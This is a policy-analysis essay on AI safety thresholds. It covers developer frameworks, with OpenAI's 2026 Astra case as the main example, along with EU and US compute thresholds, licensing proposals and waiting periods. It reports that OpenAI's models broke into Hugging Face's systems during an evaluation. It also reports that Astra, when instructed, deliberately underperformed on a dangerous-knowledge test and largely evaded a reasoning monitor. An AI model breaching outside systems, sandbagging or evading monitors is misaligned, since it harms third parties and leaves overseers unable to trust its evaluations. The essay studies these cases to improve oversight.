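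In one respect the clause is better designed than Anthropic's conditional pause. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has already released something, which is much easier than finding clear evidence of what rivals will not soon build, as Anthropic must. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra.

Most of the power to amend OpenAI's framework stays inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group's involvement. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The 2023 version also required anyone proposing a change to summarise the evidence for and against it, but the 2025 version does not. Neither version has a waiting period or prevents a looser rule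 from applying to a model already in training.

### High in biology as a precaution

OpenAI first used the high level in biology without proof that a model had reached it. In June 2025 it announced stronger safeguards because its models were getting close to that level. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as high, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards for similar reasons in May.

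OpenAI was still applying the precaution more than a year later. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it reports that Astra exceeded the warning score on three of four biology tests, two of which may have become too easy to be useful. It therefore treated the model "precautionarily" as high. OpenAI added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion, but it has not stated what result would be enough.

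On one of the four tests, whether Astra reached the warning score depended on how refusals were counted. The test has 60 questions and a warning score of 80 percent. Astra answered 63 percent correctly and refused many questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a refusal can hide knowledge, which raised Astra's score to 90 percent.

For a safety trigger, this is the right direction to err in. It also means the adjusted score can rise as developers train models to refuse more, even if their knowledge has not increased. A model that refused every question would score 100. Unless testers use a version that rarely refuses, such a test can support a decision to turn safeguards on but can rarely justify turning them off.

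### Astra, August and September 2026

During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to secure its research environment. It took the other steps in the table either because of Astra's abilities or because of both those abilities and the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
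|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber abilities in Astra and pauses work on the model that does not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | It discloses the two-week pause, keeps its largest planned training run on hold and announces changes to the framework |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | It finds that Astra meets the critical threshold |
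| 3 September | It releases Astra with stronger safeguards |

The early finding rested on only a few days of tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then spent 25 days checking it while the stricter controls were in force. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better on it than the previous model and even used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened web browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

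This is close to a well-designed confirmation rule. The second round of tests used new questions and different methods, so it did not simply repeat the errors of the first. The delay reduced protection very little because the controls came first. A rule that required two quarterly readings would have taken at least three months to confirm the result.

The 2025 amendment may have decided the result. Findings in one browser and one operating system are reasonable evidence about "many" hardened systems, but not about "all software projects", the 2023 wording. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to rely on the second route, attacks planned and carried out from a high-level goal, but its public summary of the finding closely follows the first route.

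### Whether the halt applied

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it declared Astra critical before making the update. At that point, the framework still contained detailed examples of safeguards only for the high level.

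OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. On 7 August it stopped only the activities that fell short of the new controls, and it restarted the large run four days before the formal finding. It could defend this under the framework's wording, because until 1 September it had only failed to rule out the critical level, and by then it had specified controls that it considered sufficient. A supporter of the framework might add that the threat of a halt was effective, since the company built controls in weeks that it might otherwise have put off.

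The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the standard while the model was on hold pending that standard, and then judged that it had met it. OpenAI may well have judged correctly, but outsiders cannot compare the August controls with an earlier critical standard because OpenAI had not published one. As the models of commitment predict, a developer that leaves the requirements for its top level blank will face pressure to make them lenient, because it will have to fill them in when it has the most to lose from strict ones.

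OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a similar hypothetical case. Testers discover a better way of prompting and project that a model will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months, once its training ends. Training then stops until safeguards are ready. The actual warning came much later, with the first announcement about Astra only 27 days before its release. Six months would have left time to publish a standard and let outsiders comment on it, but a trigger that depends on a six-month forecast could also reverse when the forecast does.

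### Safeguards, costs and tests that a model can fail on purpose

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a small-scale trigger for stopping a model's activity. Automated monitors watch Astra and other advanced models as they work and alert staff if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to stop the activity. This default is better than the one for the main thresholds in OpenAI's framework, which set neither a deadline nor an outcome for when the evidence is still unclear. For example, an advisory group that asks for more research on a model faces no deadline.

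Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work uses. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later. It also trained Astra to resist misuse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that used tricks to get help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor.

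These measures protect against a danger that OpenAI can test for only when its models perform as well as they can. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. That drop would have been enough to switch off the safeguards in the invented biology case, where the line is 70 percent. When the researchers also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. OpenAI concludes in the system card that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably.

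Astra did this on instruction, and OpenAI does not report that it does so unprompted. The result still supports asymmetric rules, because a high score shows that a model has an ability, barring leaked questions and lucky guesses, while a low score may mean only that the model did not show it. An exit rule should therefore require stronger evidence than a lower score on a repeat of the same test, such as a low score from a version of the model that testers have specially trained to do its best.

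### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin (2026) described this in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* as a rewrite of a document that no longer fits the systems OpenAI builds. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it, and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

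The posts dated 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page did not include the new framework. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release, but did not present it as a new version of the framework. Three months after the announcement, outsiders could not tell whether the rewrite would change the thresholds, the halt or the clause about rivals. OpenAI has also called for standards, shared with other developers and governments, on when development should slow or stop.

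The advantage of a delay is that OpenAI will not be rewriting the critical threshold while it decides whether Astra meets it. But the next critical model may arrive under the same incomplete rule. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing the critical safeguards first and finishing the rest of the rewrite later.

Other changes can affect a trigger without amending its text. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the new document depends on legal compute thresholds, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore fall under one and not the other. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July, weeks before the Astra finding, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic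 risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Under the 2023 framework, that team produced the monthly reports that the thresholds depended on.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework centres on the buffer zone. It calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels, and defines each as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. Below each level is an alert threshold, a score on "early warning evaluations" that a model is supposed to reach before it reaches the level itself.

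In the first version of the framework, in May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The alert had to leave an adequate safety margin for growth between tests. The second version, in February 2025, replaced the numbers with a promise to test regularly. An alert now means that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or move the alert threshold.

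This definition correctly bases the margin on growth between tests, but it leaves out the time needed to install safeguards. If growth is ninefold a year and tests are six months apart, allowing three more months for installation raises the required margin from a factor of 3 to about 5.2. The omission matters more for theft of the model and risks from internal use than for misuse by customers, because the company can delay a release until the safeguards are ready.

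When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The alert alone does not require the full safeguards. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

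A false alarm at this stage only leads to some extra testing, so the company can set the alert threshold low. The main drawback is that it can adjust the threshold whenever its view of progress changes. Forecasts have reversed so often that the threshold could move down one year and up the next. Allowing the company to lower the threshold at once, but to raise it only at a scheduled review, would preserve its ability to respond quickly to signs of faster progress.

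Version 3.0, from September 2025, kept this approach and widened its scope. METR sorts its critical levels into three groups: misuse, AI research and misalignment. One of the misuse levels depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, that comparison does not change when a rival releases a similar model.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

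METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve policies shows which elements each developer had written down by then. The table gives the entries most relevant to how a trigger behaves.

| Element | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When or how often to test | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
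| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Provision for updating the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The nine common elements that METR found do not include an exit rule. All twelve policies provide for their own amendment, so developers have thought much more about changing their rules than about how a model might leave a status while the rules stay the same. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no exit rule either. Under it, OpenAI judges each new model afresh and reuses safeguards it has already built. Sunk costs may still keep those safeguards in place, as in Dixit's model.

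Meta and Microsoft come closest to having a buffer zone, because both use graded levels. Meta has moderate and high levels below its critical one, and defines them by how much a model helps someone towards a catastrophic scenario. Microsoft rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. A rise from medium to high is a warning that the critical level may be near, although a qualitative scale cannot show how near. Amazon bases its safeguards on a single kind of threshold, for critical capabilities.

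Microsoft, like OpenAI, first screens a model and then studies it more deeply if the screening suggests danger. The deeper study reduces false alarms, as a second reading would, and can also examine different evidence. It matters which safeguards apply until the deeper study is finished. Amazon applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Under that wording, the obligation for Astra would have begun around 1 September, when OpenAI had proof of the danger, rather than on 7 August, when it could not rule the danger out.

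xAI relies more heavily than most on numerical benchmarks, which outsiders can check more easily than judgements. But a number is only as good as the test behind it, and METR found no commitment by xAI to draw out a model's full abilities, nor a testing schedule. Astra's biology score of 63 or 90 percent, depending on how one counts refusals, shows what a developer could leave open. Microsoft made the opposite choice and defends qualitative thresholds as flexible while the science is young.

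The commitments to halt development also differ in strength. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the company's critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. NVIDIA has a condition for halting development but, by METR's count, no capability thresholds, so it is harder to tell what measurement would trigger a halt. Provisions for updating the policies range from a fixed yearly date to a general statement that the document will change. OpenAI must review its policy at least once a year but does not have to revise it.

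### What framework documents can show

Companies choose whether to publish a framework and what to put in it. By December 2025, twenty had promised one under the commitments that began at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and METR counted twelve that had published one. Comparing those twelve probably makes the industry look more careful than it is, because the companies with the least to report are the most likely not to have published.

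The frameworks are also an unreliable guide to what developers do. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave reason to expect that the company would publish an update before it had a critical model, but the company did not. It did, however, impose controls before it had established that Astra was critical, and it delayed its largest training run by weeks at what it called great cost. This was perhaps more than the framework would have led a reader to expect.

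Developers keep private many of the decisions that would show how their triggers work in practice. OpenAI publishes test results and its reasons for major releases, but outsiders cannot see how often its leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice or how close the group came to a different verdict. Companies also have more reason to announce that a model has crossed a threshold than to explain in detail why another fell just below it. As a result, outsiders have a much harder time finding missed alarms than false ones.

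Astra is a single case in which a security incident, a new level of ability and a planned release came within a few weeks of each other, and any of the three might explain why OpenAI acted quickly. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done with a published critical standard, an outside evaluator or a six-month buffer. Even if Astra's release stays safe, that would not prove the halt was unnecessary. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing every threshold decision, including those that led to no action, with its date, scores, margin and any disagreement among reviewers. Researchers could then apply other rules to that record, as with Georgia's drought indicators.

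## Laws and bills: compute thresholds, licensing and government review

A developer can rewrite its own framework whenever its leadership agrees, but changing a threshold set in law takes a legislature, a regulator or a president. These officials gain less than the developer does from the next model's release, but elections can replace them. The European Union, California and New York have enacted laws that use training compute to determine who is covered and mostly let companies set capability thresholds. None of these laws requires a permit, though several proposals from the second half of 2026 would let a government block a model.

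### The European Union's presumption

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. They must test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

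When it notifies the Commission, the provider can rebut the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show, for example, that a long training run had produced a model no more capable than much smaller ones. The model stays in the class unless the arguments persuade the Commission, so the provider bears the burden of proof. Doubt was similarly enough to trigger Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards.

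The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It weighs factors such as the model's abilities, training data and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A designation therefore lasts at least six months, and no particular measurement guarantees that it will then be removed. The Act describes reassessment only for designated models, so a provider whose model is in the class because of compute alone has to argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission.

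A developer may have replaced a frontier model before the six months are up and it can ask. The route matters most for models that stay in use for years, such as those whose weights anyone can download.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months (six if either asks for more time). This is faster than passing a new law but much slower than a company amending its own rules.

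Review duties come mainly from the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers by capability, with a safety margin for uncertainty. They check at least once a year that their framework is still adequate, and record what they changed and why. For their most capable models, they also send the EU's AI Office an updated risk report at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged or a better one is about to replace it.

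Signatories must also estimate when they will reach their next tier. This is a fairly safe way to use forecasts, because the regulator sees the estimates but no duties depend on them. A company that pushes its estimate back by two years, for example, keeps all its current duties.

The Code came out in July 2025, about two months late. The duties on general-purpose models began that August, and the Commission's power to fine their providers began a year later. In 2025 and 2026 the EU debated longer delays to other rules, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the start date of those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The proposal didn't change the compute presumption.

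### The 10²⁶ line in the United States

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report their plans, security and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The Commerce Department was supposed to keep these thresholds up to date, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce had not finished its rule by then, and probably no developer had released a model above the 10²⁶ threshold.

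California adopted the order's compute threshold after the order had ended. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that sets out their capability thresholds, follow it, and review it at least once a year.

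A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it can loosen a threshold before disclosing the change. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking the rules the company has published, but can't object that a threshold is too high. Starting in 2027, a state department will advise the legislature each year on whether to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold, and the legislature will decide.

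According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice (Ziosi et al., 2026), the law is so light because acting early may entrench ineffective rules, while acting late may leave people exposed. SB 53 is therefore meant to produce evidence for later policy. The guide also says California will need better evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents and a way to handle AI that fully automates its own research.

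The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed this ban and replaced most of the text with California's approach, including its compute and revenue thresholds. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours against California's 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

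Both state laws contain a small version of the flipping problem. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a developer that earned $520 million one year and $480 million the next would gain the full duties and then lose them, even if its models stayed the same. Requiring two years of revenue below $400 million before the full duties are lifted would prevent this. The problem hardly matters for the leading companies, whose revenue is many times the limit, but it could matter for a smaller company with a dangerous model.

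By June 2026, President Trump had issued an executive order on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government should go further and require testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the end of July, the White House was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. Developers can decline to join a voluntary scheme, and without a definition of a frontier model, the scheme also has no threshold for deciding which models to review.

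| Rule | Entry line | Exit route | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Rebuttal at notification; for designated models, reassessment after six months | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| US order, 2023 to 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | None | The Commerce Department; a president could revoke the order |
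| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Lower revenue ends the further duties | The legislature, with yearly advice |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | The legislature |

### Elections, evidence and bargaining

The January 2025 revocation resulted from an election. The Republican Party had promised it in its platform the previous summer, and no test or incident had shown that models above 10²⁶ operations were safer than people had thought. The later move towards reviewing models before release happened under the same president, so a change of party can't explain it. New evidence is a more likely cause, though lobbying probably played some part too. Ziosi and colleagues note that by then models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases.

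Other changes had different causes. New York's legislators weakened their bill in negotiations with the governor, before it applied to anyone. The Commission proposed the postponement because standards bodies were late.

Voters are entitled to change a policy, but if a threshold changes with each administration, a developer may do better by waiting for the next election than by building safeguards. An executive order is especially easy to reverse because a president can revoke it alone. A statute is harder to repeal, but also harder to correct when its indicator goes out of date. The AI Act partly avoids this tradeoff by fixing the duties in law and letting the Commission change the threshold.

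Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. As of mid-September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

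Elections also affect the argument over whether federal law should override state laws (preemption). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

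In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) strongly agrees. Events since 2023 also support a floor. When the federal reporting rule disappeared, California restored a version of its threshold within nine months. Under broad preemption, one federal reversal could remove the reporting duty nationwide. With several governments involved, however, developers must follow rules that differ in detail, such as the two deadlines for reporting incidents.

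### Why compute is steady and why it drifts

Legislators chose compute largely because a company can calculate it in advance. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if that estimate were 30 percent too high, the model would still be above the EU's threshold. By comparison, METR's estimate of one model's time horizon had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

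The total compute used to train a model can't fall, so a model's regulatory status under a compute threshold rarely changes, however often experts revise their forecasts. But the link between compute and danger keeps changing, so someone has to amend the threshold itself.

Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on what it is meant to cover. In the illustration from Anthropic's policy, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, well under the EU's threshold. To keep catching that ability, the Commission would have to cut the threshold to a third every year. In the same illustration, training compute triples each year. If the largest runs all grew at that pace, the Commission would have to triple the threshold every year to keep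 covering only the most advanced models. After three years, the threshold would be about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP under the first aim and 2.7 × 10²⁶ under the second, a factor of 729 apart.

The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that might require a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper computing lets more companies reach it, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to watch only a few. The right choice depends on the purpose of the rule. If a rule is meant to stop models from helping novices build weapons, its threshold should track the models' ability to do so, and should therefore fall unless defences improve. If a rule is meant to give regulators an early look at unfamiliar abilities, its threshold should track the frontier.

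Training compute also doesn't measure capability gained outside the main training run, such as when a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, gives a model more time to reason, or connects it to better tools. The same amount of computation can also be much more dangerous in one field than in another, and the 2023 order accordingly set a threshold for biological data a thousand times lower than its general one. These gaps support using compute only as a first filter, which is roughly how the EU uses it.

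On 30 November 2026 OpenAI suggested another indicator, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perplexity threshold would reflect the gain from a new algorithm that achieved the same predictions with a third of the compute, which a compute threshold would miss. Developers can measure perplexity during training, and it changes smoothly.

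A model's perplexity score depends on which text the testers use and how they divide it into tokens, and it improves if that text leaks into the training data. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, whereas much of a modern model's skill comes from later training on tasks. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do as agents. An outside body could measure every developer's models on the same secret set of texts, which would make the scores comparable and guard against leaks, but perplexity would still be an incomplete measure of what a model can do. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

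### Where the new proposals put the line

The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, keeps a compute threshold. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July as a stand-alone measure drawn from the Great American AI Act. The July version applied above 10²⁶ operations, a figure that an under secretary of commerce could adjust by rule. Developers' duties would rise with their size, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Large developers would publish frameworks and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire licensed auditors, though models themselves would not need a licence.

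An adjustable threshold helps with drift, but the official who adjusts it would be a political appointee. Congress could let that official lower the threshold immediately but raise it only after publishing the evidence and waiting, say, six months. A new administration could still loosen the rule, but only after that delay.

Other proposals base their triggers on capabilities but leave the thresholds to be defined later. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, with safeguards for each, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check that each model's safeguards matched its level. The framework doesn't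 specify how often the agencies would revise the levels, or how a model could move to a lower one.

In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as autonomy, capability and risk increase. Legislation would authorise a sequence of increasingly strong measures in advance, starting with requests for information and possibly ending with restrictions on computing power or stronger public control. Officials then wouldn't need a new law in a crisis. The paper's summary describes how measures would tighten but not how they would be relaxed. Legislators could make each of the harshest measures expire unless officials renew it on recent evidence, as with the expiring pause discussed earlier.

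OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each threshold only by demonstrating sufficient safeguards, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety and human abilities grew. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, says the first check would be how well people can monitor the model. It adds that OpenAI specified neither the first cutoff nor the evidence needed to pass.

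Downes (2026), commenting on the post in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is fair if developers judge the evidence themselves, since they could move the limit each time they reached it, but too harsh if an outside body judges it, because a developer that failed the check would have to stop. OpenAI's earlier *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favoured establishing safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities evolve. It is compatible with the November post only if the safeguards at each threshold grow at least as fast as the permitted abilities.

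These documents often leave thresholds undefined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI proposal from June, found that the proposal specified preemption far more fully than threshold definitions, measurement methods or assessors. This would be risky in a statute, because companies would get relief from state laws immediately, while the duties meant to replace those laws would not apply until the thresholds were defined. A bill could avoid this by delaying preemption until the thresholds were in force.

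### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer that finished a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

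The waiting period starts with an event and ends on a set date, so it requires no forecast and no later test result can reverse it. However, the phrase "significantly greater" leaves a loophole. If it meant a gain of 20 percent on some index, a developer could make two successive gains of 15 percent, for a total of 32 percent, and never have to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, instead of with its immediate predecessor, would close the loophole.

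Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect with the AI Futures Project's model. He assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges, and the model's authors have revised their own forecasts sharply in both directions. The comparison between policies is probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

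Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. Lifland estimates its effect on the same milestones at about two weeks and four weeks, if the company keeps it up throughout. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He thinks this gains only two or three days, though he suspects the modelled figure is too low. The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, a benefit not included in the estimate of days gained.

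Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous self-improvement is six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The gap between the wait Amodei recommends for everyone and the one his company adopts alone suggests how much competition limits a voluntary rule, which is an argument for a legal one.

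| Proposal | What triggers it | What follows | How the rule could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 10²⁶ operations | Published framework, incident reports; licensed auditors for the largest developers | Commerce Department, by rule |
| *A Safety and Security Framework* | A hazard level set by federal agencies | Safeguards to match, checked by examiners inside the company | Not stated |
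| Microsoft | A frontier-defining model, or rising autonomy and risk | Government testing, then graduated limits | Governments, under powers granted in advance |
| OpenAI | Successive levels of ability relative to people | No further progress until the developer shows adequate safeguards | Limits rise with confidence in safety |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | No use in building successors for 60 to 90 days | An agency could lengthen it |

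### The case against licensing

Amodei's plan would also let the government block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, a power close to a licensing trigger. The plan had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

Nobody, including regulators, knows how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one in borderline cases, yet licensing turns an uncertain assessment into a yes or no with billions of dollars depending on it. Lifland, who supports giving government this power, concedes that contested judgements seem unavoidable given the state of the science. He replies that somebody has to make the judgement, and that government is better placed to do so than a company weighing the risks of its own product. The uncertainty exists with or without licensing, but a licence determines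 who bears the consequences of an error. The report that METR criticised in May shows how a developer can reach a confident conclusion on weak evidence.

Delay is a more practical objection. A 90-day review would take up much of the period in which a new model leads the market, and an understaffed agency could take much longer. A deadline helps, but the law must also specify what happens if the agency misses it. Allowing release by default would reward companies for overwhelming the agency with documents, while blocking it would let the agency ban a product by doing nothing. The law could block release by default for a short first period, which would start only when the developer has given full access, and require the agency to justify any extension with evidence.

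Licensing may also protect companies that already have lawyers and testing teams. Amodei runs one such company, so his support doesn't refute this concern. Compute and revenue thresholds exempt small developers, but as algorithms improve, small developers will be able to build models as dangerous as today's largest. Legislators can limit the harm to competition by making government testing free and by basing permits on stated tests instead of a company's general reputation.

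A government that can block a model could use that power to punish a company that has displeased it. Amodei asks for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, went much further in limiting the government's power. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

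That standard prevents abuse, but it also misses real dangers, and those usually do more harm than false alarms. A court that required the danger to be more likely than not would let through a model with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. Congress could set different standards for short and long holds. An agency could hold a model for 30 days on reasonable doubt, but would need a court's approval, based on stronger evidence, to hold it longer.

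A release permit also comes too late for dangers that arise during internal tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei's version therefore covers training and internal use as well, which makes it more useful but more intrusive.

A domestic licence does not bind developers abroad. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. He would also rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than wait for models to reach capability thresholds. Such a cap is stable for the same reasons as a compute threshold. It also drifts for the same reason, because better AI researchers would get more progress from each unit of computing power.

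### Whether a capability-based duty can end

The EU's reassessment of designated models comes closest to an exit rule for a capability-based duty, but the Commission can refuse regardless of the model's measured capability. California and New York leave exit rules to company frameworks, and METR's comparison found none among the elements those frameworks share. Amodei's waiting period ends after a fixed time, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. Under OpenAI's thresholds, a developer that demonstrates adequate safeguards can move on to stronger models, but with the safeguards still in place.

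Legislators may not have needed such a rule yet, because developers replace most models before anyone would ask to lift their safeguards. It will matter more when an ability becomes less dangerous without changing. For example, once software companies have fixed the flaws that a model can find, the model is less dangerous, but its score on a hacking test stays the same. A company that relies on test scores would keep the safeguard indefinitely or raise the threshold, and raising it would look self-serving even if it was justified.

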